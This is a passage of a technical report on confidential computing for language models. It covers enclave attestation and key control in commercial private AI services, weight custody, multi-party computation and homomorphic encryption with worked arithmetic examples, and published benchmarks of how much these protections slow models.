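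Google initially let outsiders verify less. Its internal systems compared each server with Google's own reference values and gave a secret key to those that passed. Phones accepted any server that could prove it had the key. Google published the software's fingerprints but had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for an open enclave service, described Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

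Google announced changes to Private AI Compute in September 2026 in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), the company published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones would also be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

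The journal app from sol pbc has a built-in list of acceptable values. The app is open source, so the company cannot change the list without releasing a new version that everyone can see. For a service with a single app, this achieves much of what a log would.

An outside audit can find flaws that a fingerprint would never reveal, but only in the versions and components that the auditors examine. NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review* reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the architecture and selected components. Apple commissions quarterly audit reports on how it sets up and protects its servers, but the auditors give no opinion on its AI services.

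### Who can change or stop a service

A log shows outsiders a change but gives them no power to refuse it. Apple says that it keeps complete control over the Private Cloud Compute software, including on Google's machines, and that its devices trust only software it has approved. Google writes the software for Private AI Compute and decides which servers receive the secret key. Meta can introduce a new program or model for WhatsApp once Cloudflare has logged and signed its fingerprint.

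| Service | Who changes the software | Who controls the keys | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Google Cloud | Apple | Devices encrypt only to software that Apple has approved | Apple; Google can stop its own machines |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Google issues the servers' key | Google |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Meta, with Cloudflare's signature | Each phone and enclave create a temporary key | Meta; Cloudflare could block connections |
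| sol pbc's journal | sol pbc | The app encrypts only to machines that pass its checks | sol pbc; Microsoft can stop its own machines |

If the enclaves work as designed, Meta's engineers cannot log in to a running enclave and read messages. Google designed its service so that staff cannot gain access even in an emergency. These restrictions apply to users' data, but they do not stop Apple, Google or Meta from retraining a model, withdrawing it or using another copy outside the enclaves.

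Apple's arrangement with Google comes closest to dividing the roles between large companies. NVIDIA describes the new models as custom-built by Apple and Google, and Google hosts the servers for the largest one. If Google shut those servers down, Apple would have to find other machines for its most demanding requests. This gives Google considerable bargaining power but no technical way to approve or reject a particular use of the model.

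### When another organisation holds a necessary key

Cloudflare has a stronger position in WhatsApp's service because phones reject software that it has not signed. It also signs the revocation list, which names software that Meta has withdrawn. Meta issues a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. Phones will not connect without a valid list, so if Cloudflare stopped signing, Private Processing would become unusable within about a day, even if Meta changed nothing.

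Cloudflare has a veto, enforced by technology, over a language-model service open to the public. The veto is meant to keep phones from using withdrawn software, not to give Cloudflare a say in how Meta uses AI. Cloudflare checks that entries are unique, dated and in sequence. It does not assess what the software does, and it cannot work out the models or prompts from their fingerprints.

Meta could also get around a refusal by Cloudflare. Cloudflare's public key is built into WhatsApp, but Meta writes WhatsApp and could release an update that accepts another company's signatures, so Cloudflare can block a service only for a time. Even without an update, Meta could run the same model on ordinary servers for some other purpose.

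The companies that operate relays also hold some power, and their relays protect users only if the companies stay independent of Apple and Meta. Phones using Meta's service need Fastly both to open a connection and to fetch the keys that hide their identity from Meta. Apple uses Fastly and Cloudflare for its relays. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if these two companies colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and steer that person's request to a compromised server.

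Chip manufacturers hold the attestation keys, which are used to certify that hardware is genuine. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) criticised Apple's original design because Apple effectively owned these keys, so it both ran the service and certified the machines. On Google Cloud, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised. It also records every machine in a ledger that nobody can edit. These measures should prevent a single dishonest manufacturer from passing off a fake machine as genuine. But the chips sign their attestation reports automatically, and manufacturers don't decide whether Apple should answer a request.

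Users may soon hold necessary keys as well. Private AI Compute originally retained nothing after a task ended. Google now plans to let it store encrypted memories that only keys on the user's devices can unlock. An enclave would briefly decrypt the memories to answer a request, add anything new and encrypt them again. A user who withheld the key could keep Google from reading those memories, but would have no influence over how Gemini serves anyone else.

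All of this depends on the enclaves remaining secure. Gascón and Raykova, who work on Google's enclave systems, expect researchers to keep finding ways to extract information from them.

### Protecting weights on a customer's premises

The consumer services protect people's data from the company that runs the model. Some developers instead need to prevent customers from copying the weights they send them, because governments and large companies want to run valuable models on machines they control.

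Google Distributed Cloud, which places Google's cloud technology on customers' own sites, is the best-known example. NVIDIA has described the design for protecting Gemini there with enclaves, but its description does not establish whether customers use this protection routinely or for which versions of Gemini. Under this design, Google would set the conditions for decrypting the model.

A newer standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, would let any developer set such conditions. The enclave company OPAQUE released it as a developer preview in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the decryption key is released only when attestation evidence meets conditions the model's developer has signed. The conditions can require a report from the GPU as well as the processor, and the key service sends the key in a form that only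 the approved enclave can open. The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change. OPAQUE reported running this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs in an ordinary program with made-up attestation evidence, and its 91 tests check the standard's logic without verifying any GPU signatures. This work shows a working design but does not show that the standard protects weights in regular use.

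Each side would have some power over this kind of installation. The developer could refuse to release the key, and the customer could switch off the machines, though shutting them down would stop only the customer's own copy of the model.

Cloud companies are extending this kind of protection to more hardware. Google's TPU 8tx system connects TPUs to AMD processors so that weights and prompts stay encrypted in the processors' memory and on the way to the TPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that Google aims the system at regulated businesses and governments that want to train and adapt models on private data. The article also noted that, according to Google's documentation, customers still could not attach TPUs to Google's confidential virtual machines.

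### MedPerf's tests of medical models

Medical researchers have used enclaves to test models without exposing the weights. MedPerf, a platform from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, originally let hospitals test models on patient data that never left the hospital, but developers had to send their models to each hospital. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space, Google Cloud's enclave service.

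Either party can prevent such a test, the developer by withholding its model or the hospital by withholding its scans, but the hospital has no say over the model once the test is over. In Trask and colleagues' own double-blind evaluations, the technology enforces more of the agreement. The enclave runs code only after both parties have approved it, although whichever party hosts the enclave can switch it off.

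## Laboratory tests of language models under encryption and multi-party computation

An enclave's protection depends on its hardware, while MPC and HE rely on mathematics. If a model's weights exist only as secret shares or in encrypted form under a joint key, no single party can run the model, even by attacking the chips. In 2018, Martic and colleagues ruled out both methods for training large networks. Researchers have since used them to run language models with up to 8 billion weights. However, most of these tests hide a user's prompt from a server that can read the weights, so they give nobody else any control over the model.

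### Multiplying two secret numbers

Alice and Bob can add secret-shared weights without exchanging messages. To multiply the weights, they need a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. A third party called a dealer usually generates the triple in advance and gives Alice and Bob shares of it, so neither knows any of the three numbers.

Suppose they want to multiply the weight 0.37, which they still hold as shares of 37, by a secret input of 6. The modulus is again 1,000.

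| | Value | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *x* | 37 | 812 | 225 |
| Input *y* | 6 | 450 | 556 |
| *a* | 15 | 700 | 315 |
| *b* | 4 | 120 | 884 |
| *c* | 60 | 900 | 160 |

1. Each subtracts their share of *a* from their share of *x*. Alice gets 112 and Bob gets −90, which wraps round to 910. They tell each other these results, whose sum wraps round to *d* = 22.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. Alice gets 330, Bob gets 672, and the sum wraps round to *e* = 2.
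3. Alice uses her own shares to compute *c* + *d* × *b* + *e* × *a*, and adds *d* × *e*. This gives 900 + 2,640 + 1,400 + 44 = 4,984, which wraps round to 984.
4. Bob does the same without the last term. He gets 160 + 19,448 + 630 = 20,238, which wraps round to 238.
5. Their results add up to 1,222, which wraps round to 222 and stands for 2.22, the correct product.

The method works because *x* = *a* + *d* and *y* = *b* + *e*, so *xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*.

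Both parties learn *d* and *e*, but each of these is a secret number minus a random one that neither party knows, so it reveals nothing about the secret. Each triple can safely be used only once, because if Alice and Bob reused *a* for a second weight, subtracting one value of *d* from the other would give them the difference between the two weights.

Every multiplication of two secret numbers therefore uses up a fresh triple and requires the parties to communicate. They can bundle many multiplications into one exchange of messages, but they must finish one layer of the model before starting the next, so a slow connection delays them at every layer.

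The exchange also provides the veto, because Alice cannot continue if Bob sends nothing in the first step. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of this field, mentions refusing to send data as an attack that stops the model from answering but leaves everyone's data private.

A dealer complicates joint control. The dealer knows *a* and Alice knows *d*, so if they colluded, they could add the two numbers and recover the weight. The dealer could also stop the model by withholding further triples. The parties can generate triples together instead, but this takes considerably more work.

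### Decrypting with a divided key

In threshold homomorphic encryption, several parties jointly hold the key, as in HE-OFT. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) sets out the arithmetic for a version in which every key holder must take part.

An encrypted number consists of two parts, *c*₀ and *c*₁. Decrypting it means computing *c*₀ + *c*₁ × *s*, where the secret key *s* is the sum of the parties' own keys. If Alice's key is 2 and Bob's is 5, then *s* is 7, though neither of them ever computes it. Suppose the message is 5, scaled up to 500 to leave room for small errors, and its encryption is the pair 254 and 321.

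1. Alice multiplies 321 by her key and adds a little random noise: 2 × 321 + 1 = 643.
2. Bob does the same: 5 × 321 + 2 = 1,607, which wraps round to 607.
3. Anyone can now add 254 + 643 + 607 = 1,504, which wraps round to 504. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 500, and so the message 5.

Without Bob's contribution the sum is 897, which gives no information about the message. The noise protects the keys. Without it, anyone could divide Alice's 642 by 321 to find her key. Real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of these single numbers.

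Chen and Khisti used this technique to divide a model between servers. A gateway server holds the first few layers and communicates with the user. Remote servers hold shares of the weights in the later layers, so they must work together to run those layers. The user's data stays private even if most of the servers pool their data, provided they all follow the protocol. Compared with Delphi, an earlier two-party protocol, the design reduced the user's online time by a factor of up to 9.9 and the user's communication by a factor of up to 18.5. Chen and Khisti cite models of GPT-4's size as a reason for splitting the weights, but these results don't show how fast the servers could run such a model.

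### Why softmax costs so much

A language model mostly performs large matrix multiplications, which both methods handle fairly well. Between these multiplications, the model applies other functions, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

CKKS, the encryption scheme behind most of the tests below, can add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers but cannot divide or take exponentials. Programmers therefore approximate these functions with long chains of multiplications. Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels. The set-up in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) has 13 levels available before the server has to restore them with an operation called a bootstrap. One bootstrap takes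 0.37 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

Bootstrapping also prevents key holders from using their veto before decryption. A server can bootstrap alone with auxiliary keys that it receives at the start, whereas HE-OFT's collective refresh needs the key holders' help.

Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *ROSETTA* that softmax and similar functions take up more than 70% of the time needed to generate each piece of text under encryption. The hard part of softmax was dividing by a total that can be very large or very small, because the chain of multiplications used to compute the division has to be accurate over the whole range. A softmax over 1,024 numbers took 44.1 seconds with the CKKS encryption scheme alone. Doing only the division in a second scheme, which can look up answers in a table, reduced this to 22.2 seconds.

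MPC has a similar problem because the parties need many rounds of messages to compare secret numbers. Function secret sharing reduces the number of rounds. The parties reveal a number with a random mask added, then each use keys to compute a share of the function's result. But each key works only once, and a query needs keys for every such number in every layer. Xue and colleagues put the one-time material at 256 GB for a single query to LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

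### Speeds under homomorphic encryption

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of the best-known results cover only the processing of the prompt.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. The 21.6-second result is close to the 20 seconds reported for an earlier system, Sylph. The system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took about six minutes on a single H100 for a prompt of the same length.

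Writing the answer takes much longer than reading the prompt. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. Reading a 4,096-token prompt took 85 seconds, and writing each token of the answer took 33 seconds. Only the last 128 tokens of the prompt were secret, on the assumption that users can put anything confidential at the end.

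Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, estimated that a complete run of Llama-3-8B would take 1.61 minutes per token on one NVIDIA A100. They timed the operations within a layer and calculated the total from those times. ROSETTA, with its faster division, was 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir.

Cachemir does not choose the next token under encryption. With such a system, the user has to decrypt the model's scores, pick a token, encrypt it and send it back for every token generated. Kanpak and Unat moved this loop to the server so that the user could go offline. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with less than 2% as many weights as these Llama models, the prompt took 4,630 seconds on one H100, and each token after that took 544 seconds. For Llama-3-8B, they calculated that the bootstraps alone would take 26 minutes per token, even with a short text of 32 tokens.

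Sending every token back inconveniences a private user, but it could be useful for shared governance. If several parties held the key jointly, each could stop the answer at any token. With Kanpak and Unat's loop, they could only refuse to decrypt the finished text.

In these tests, though, the user alone holds the key, which protects only that user's text. The server has the weights in readable form and can run the model for anyone else without encryption.

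### Speeds under multi-party computation

*PUMA* (2023) was the first MPC system tested on a model with 7 billion weights, according to the review *From Models to Services* (2026). Three parties running it took about five minutes to generate each token with LLaMA-7B. The review adds that most tests of cryptographic methods still use models of about BERT's size or smaller. BERT-base, the usual test case, dates from 2018 and has about 110 million weights.

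Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, used function secret sharing between two servers, each with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. LLaMA-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds to process a 64-token text in a single pass, which does not include the time to generate an answer. The pass used 160 GB of one-time keys, which a dealer took another 6.6 seconds to generate. Here too the aim was to protect the prompt, and the weights are treated as public by default. The method also works with secret-shared weights, but with more overhead.

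Computation takes much longer when the servers are far apart. One pass of BERT-base took 1.1 seconds in the laboratory. Ma and colleagues calculated that it would take 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower connection with a 4-millisecond delay. Delays between parties on different continents would be many times longer than 4 milliseconds.

### Parties that cheat

Nearly all of these systems assume that the parties are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn more than they should. This is a strong assumption to make about companies or governments that disagree over what a model should do. In the multiplication example, Bob could add 100 to his final share, which would change the product from 2.22 to 3.22, and Alice could not detect the change.

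Stronger protocols attach a tag to each secret number, computed with a key that no single party knows. If someone alters a share, it no longer matches its tag and the others abandon the computation. Xue and colleagues estimated how much this protection would slow a system in which each server contains a small trusted hardware module. A pass of BERT-base over a local network would take 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds under a protocol that assumes the parties are honest. Across four models, they estimated that the protection would make computation 2.5 to 3.5 times slower.

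These numbers come from a performance model of a proposed chip. The module also sees the inputs, so the design again relies partly on hardware security. For a comparable protocol with an outside dealer and no trusted modules, Xue and colleagues put the time at 43.9 seconds, most of it spent distributing 37.6 GB of keys.

Authentication tags make it very hard for a party to falsify an answer without being detected, but the protocol does not force any party to continue the computation. This suits shared governance because each party keeps its veto while being protected against cheating.

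### Who can read the weights

All the systems in this table assume honest-but-curious parties.

| Work | Model | Reported speed | Parties | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 21.6 s for a 128-token prompt | User, and server with 8 RTX PRO 6000s | The server |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 33 s per token | User, and server with 8 RTX 4090s | The server |
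| Yu, Soto and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 97 s per token | User, and server with 1 A100 | The server |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 544 s per token | User, and server with 1 H100 | The server |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 s for one pass over 64 tokens | Dealer, and 2 servers with 1 RTX PRO 6000 each | Everyone, by default |
| *PUMA* | LLaMA-7B | About 300 s per token | 3 computing parties | None of the three alone |

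The HE systems leave the weights unencrypted because multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers.

MPC systems more often hide the weights as well. In the usual arrangement, as *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes it, parties who do not collude hold shares of both the inputs and the weights. *PUMA* uses this arrangement. In *SecureRouter* (2026), which sends each query to a suitable model in a protected pool, the user and the model's provider hold the shares. These designs and *SECO* come closest to joint control of a model.

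The strength of each party's veto depends on how many shares are needed to rebuild the weights. Three-party protocols often assume that at least two parties are honest. If two collude, they can rebuild the model without the third's consent. Whoever splits the model into shares may also keep the original, as in the scheme that Reuel and colleagues sketch.

### Encrypted fine-tuning

Work on training has concentrated on fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a comparatively small amount of new data. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025), the French company Zama showed how to do this under HE by adapting Llama-3.2-1B. It used LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The data's owner directs the training and sends the heavy calculations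 to other computers, which never receive the data or the gradients in readable form. The method keeps the owner's data secret but does not divide control of the model, because anyone can download the original weights.

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) goes further by using MPC to secret-share both the developer's weights and the data owner's examples, so neither party can carry out the tuning without the other. Like the work of Frery and colleagues, it covers adaptation of an existing model by honest parties, and the developer still has the original. HE-OFT uses a joint key but also adapts an existing model. The three parties behind the medical classifier trained a model from scratch, but a tiny one.

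No test described here trains a large language model from scratch under either method.

### From a reported speed to a frontier model

Park and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate how long a user would wait for an answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words:

85 seconds + 1,000 × 33 seconds = 33,085 seconds, or about 9.2 hours.

This assumes that every token takes the same amount of time, although the model has more text to process as the answer grows. An ordinary chatbot writes the same answer in under a minute.

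A model with a trillion weights is about 140 times as large as Llama-2-7B. If the time grew in proportion to size, each token would take about an hour and 20 minutes on the same eight graphics cards. The true figure could be many times higher or lower.

The estimate could be too high because a developer would use many more GPUs, though in tests by You and colleagues, eight GPUs ran Llama-3-8B less than four times as fast as one. Many very large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but a server working on encrypted numbers cannot determine which weights are needed and might have to compute with all of them. *SecureRouter* avoids a similar problem with a protocol that fetches the right model without revealing which one it is.

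The estimate may also be too low. Park and colleagues note that larger models produce more extreme internal values, which require longer chains of multiplications to handle accurately. Shared governance would also require encrypted weights, and multiplying by encrypted weights takes more computation than multiplying by readable ones.

Memory would also be a problem. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated that Llama-3-8B takes up 112 terabytes once its weights are converted to the form CKKS needs. They shrank this about a hundredfold by exploiting regular patterns in the converted weights, but encrypted weights look random and have no such patterns.

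Training is even harder to predict. It adds a backward pass and repeats both passes over an enormous amount of text. The approximations that replace softmax and division seem harmless when a model is only answering. In tests by Yu, Soto and colleagues, they did not change how well Llama-3-8B predicted text. During training, small errors could build up over many thousands of updates, and nobody has run a large enough test to find out whether they do.

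### Faster software and special chips

The main reason for optimism is how quickly running times have improved. In 2018 Martic and colleagues judged both methods by their overhead for a single multiplication, whereas researchers now time whole language models. *From Models to Services* points out that these models still run orders of magnitude slower than they do without encryption. According to Park and colleagues, an early version of *Cerium* took 295 seconds on eight H100s to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. About a year later, software from You and colleagues took 25.3 seconds on the same number and type of GPU. On a single A100, it also ran BERT-base 24.5 times as fast as the original program for the same method.

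If speed increased tenfold each year, Park and colleagues' 33 seconds per token would fall to a twentieth of a second in about three years. Gains of that size may not continue, because some came from fixing wasteful use of the GPUs, which can be done only once. In a test by You and colleagues, their software was at most 1.24 times as fast as the published version of *Cerium* on the same encrypted calculation.

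Engineers have designed several chips solely for HE, which could help, but probably by less than people once hoped. On small tasks, GPU software by Jayashankar and colleagues matched the speed of one design, CraterLake, and took at most 4.4 times as long as the fastest, Cinnamon, which uses several chips. The researchers consider these designs impractical to produce widely for now because the chips require advanced manufacturing and are expensive to make.

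Companies make more confident claims than the laboratory papers do. Cornami, which designs computing hardware, and the start-up DESILO announced that they had deployed a language model under homomorphic encryption (HE) with "real-world speed and accuracy" (Cornami, 2025). The announcement promotes a product, and it gives no time per token, so the claimed speed cannot be compared with the laboratory results.

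## How fast and how secure enclaves are for large models

A well-configured secure enclave slows a large language model by a few per cent. The model's multiplications take about as long as usual, and most of the extra time goes on protecting data moving between chips. But everyone who relies on the enclave has to trust the companies that made the chips and whoever has physical custody of them.

### Paired runs on eight GPUs

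The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. They used one server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and ran each workload with the protection on and off, keeping the disks, models and GPUs the same.

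The main inference test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights that uses 6 billion of them for each token. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. On eight GPUs, protection lowered throughput (the total number of tokens per second) by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. On four GPUs, it lowered throughput by 1.5%. These figures are medians of five runs for each setting, and single runs varied by about two percentage points.

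With standard software settings, the losses were ten times as large. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on a single GPU with the released version of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. With protection on, the copy blocks all other work, so the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes.

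Asad and Grunseid fixed this with a patch that moves the copying to a separate worker. The patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. With it, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% of its speed on one GPU in most tests, although the loss reached 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and long answers.

### Encrypted commands and encrypted traffic

Some of the remaining slowdown comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command starts a small piece of work, such as one matrix multiplication, and must pass through an encrypted channel when protection is on. Asad and Grunseid measured a rise from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds per command. A model may need nearly two hundred commands for every token it generates, so these delays can add up.

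To isolate this effect, they wrote a stripped-down imitation of a language model that issues 181 commands per step. They ran it with the commands sent one by one, and again with all 181 recorded in advance as a group that the GPU can replay with a single instruction.

| How the commands were sent | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 times |
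| As one group | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 times |

The arithmetic was the same each time, so nearly all of the slowdown came from sending the commands. At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands would add about 2,200 microseconds, but protection added 3,700. Protection evidently delays commands more in a realistic sequence than in isolation, and Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, they measured about 31 microseconds per command.

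Ordinary serving software groups only some of its commands. With vLLM, another widely used program, about 185 commands remained per step, and Qwen3.5-9B slowed from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. The delay is fixed for each step, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time when a server processes many requests together.

Grouping commands doesn't reduce the rest of the slowdown, which comes from traffic between GPUs. A large model runs on several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Encrypting this traffic cut the available bandwidth by 10 to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

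This matters less for longer answers. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. With MiniMax-M2.7, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

The loss also depends on how engineers divide the model. Attention layers relate the tokens of a text to one another. When engineers split these layers across GPUs, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With Qwen3.5-397B, a model of 397 billion weights, they left the attention layers whole, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

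Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works, without testing it, and measured how much it slows the model. Their measurements exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting a protected machine.

### What other measurements found

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similar figures for the company's own hardware. On a server with B300 GPUs, the successor to the B200, Qwen3.5-397B lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the loss exceeded 2% in 12 of its 14 test settings.

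Researchers outside NVIDIA measured larger losses. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single H100 for Mozilla. With protection on, Mistral-7B lost 15.0% of its speed and Qwen3-30B lost 17.5%. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected speed, while the other tests divide by the unprotected speed. The larger model also reached its maximum load sooner with protection on, so a company that planned capacity from a lightly loaded test could buy too few GPUs.

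*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports speed losses of 13 to 27% on B300s for models with 26 to 35 billion weights. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which also develops confidential-computing software. A large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and they traced the loss to the path between the protected processor and the GPU. Changing one software setting closed 57% of the gap, and a patch much like the one Asad and Grunseid used closed up to 92% in some runs. Yin and Wang had the B300 server only briefly, so most of these results are single measurements.

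| Work | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | 4 or 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang, standard software | B300 | Four models of 26 to 35 billion weights | 13% to 27% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15.0% and 17.5% |

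The software probably explains most of the spread. The two teams with the lowest losses had patched their serving programs, and in both Blackwell studies by outside companies, patching recovered most of the loss. But a low loss on one generation of chips may not carry over to the next. When Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two GPUs, protection reduced throughput by about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300, because the B300 finished its calculations sooner while the encrypted path stayed just as slow.

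Even the worst of these figures is much smaller than the overhead of MPC or HE. Parties that wanted to run a model under joint control could make up a 39% loss by buying about 64% more GPUs, so speed alone gives them little reason to reject enclaves for inference.

### From one server to a rack

A single server may already have enough memory to run some frontier models. Each B200 in the tests had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight has 1,464 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which leaves some room for the text it is working on. A model with several trillion weights would not fit. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid tested had well under a trillion weights.

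NVIDIA's newest systems should remove this limit. The company describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single protected domain that performs almost as well as an unprotected rack, but it gives no measurements. According to a Chinese news story, Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA extended protection to the previous generation of 72-GPU racks in October 2026, and Google Cloud added support for it on machines of that type.

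Cloud companies have been more cautious about what already works. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said it "intends" to bring the protection to new servers with eight Rubin GPUs. Corvex (2026), a smaller competitor, said in March that it was among the first to encrypt traffic between GPUs in production on B200 servers, but its announcement doesn't include speeds or the number of machines.

Larger systems also add components that customers have to trust. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, a program called Fabric Manager runs on the host's side, outside the enclave, and sets up the switches that connect the GPUs. Attestation lets a customer check that the GPUs are genuine and in protected mode, but it does not cover Fabric Manager or the routes it programs into the switches. Under joint control, the party that operates the server would therefore control a part that the others cannot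 inspect.

### Training inside enclaves

Asad and Grunseid also trained two models of their own on the eight B200s. A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, a slowdown of 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a model with about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. Training the 41-billion-weight model with less precise 8-bit numbers raised its slowdown to 24%. The slowdowns came entirely from encrypted traffic between GPUs, and no software patch removed them.

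These appear to be the largest confidential training runs with published measurements. They are very small by the standards of frontier training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

In the protected run, each GPU performed 550 trillion operations a second, so eight of them would need about 2.7 billion seconds, or 86 years. Finishing in 100 days at the same speed would take more than 300 such servers, or about 2,500 GPUs. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, NVIDIA was producing more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month by late 2026. That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month, far more than the 100-day run would need.

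The biggest gap in confidential training is in communication between servers, where several hundred machines would have to exchange their results constantly. In an ordinary cluster, a GPU can send data straight to the network. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA's protection blocks this route, so the data has to travel from the GPU to the main processor, across the network, and through another processor to the receiving GPU. The encrypted link between processor and GPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, compared with the 510 gigabytes a second that Yin and Wang measured between two protected GPUs in the same server.

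Nobody has published how much this detour would slow a large training run. The 10 to 13% figure from a single server is therefore a poor guide, and the slowdown could be much higher unless engineers find ways to send less data. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, is meant to let GPUs and network cards exchange data inside the protected area, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it.

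Encrypting the network separately does not solve the problem either. CoreWeave encrypts traffic across its backbone, which protects it from outsiders, but CoreWeave runs that encryption. The parties to a jointly governed training run would want the encryption to begin and end inside enclaves they had all checked.

### Who has to be trusted

Users of an enclave trust the companies that designed it instead of the machine's operator. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclave technology, users assume that AMD built no back door into the chip, keeps its most important signing keys safe, issues genuine certificates and has left no exploitable flaw in the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip's security functions.

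Attestation depends on the same companies. Intel and AMD organise their keys differently, but *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that in both cases a report can be trusted only as far as the chain of certificates behind it, which ends with the manufacturer. NVIDIA also runs a service that compares a machine's evidence with a list of known good values, so anyone who relies on it trusts NVIDIA both to make the chip and to check the evidence.

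A protected GPU server usually combines an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs. The main processor's enclave receives the key that decrypts the model and passes the weights to the GPUs. If either company's protection fails, someone may be able to read the weights, so both companies must be trusted. Apple requires evidence from two vendors, which guards against fake machines but doesn't protect the weights if one company's protection fails.

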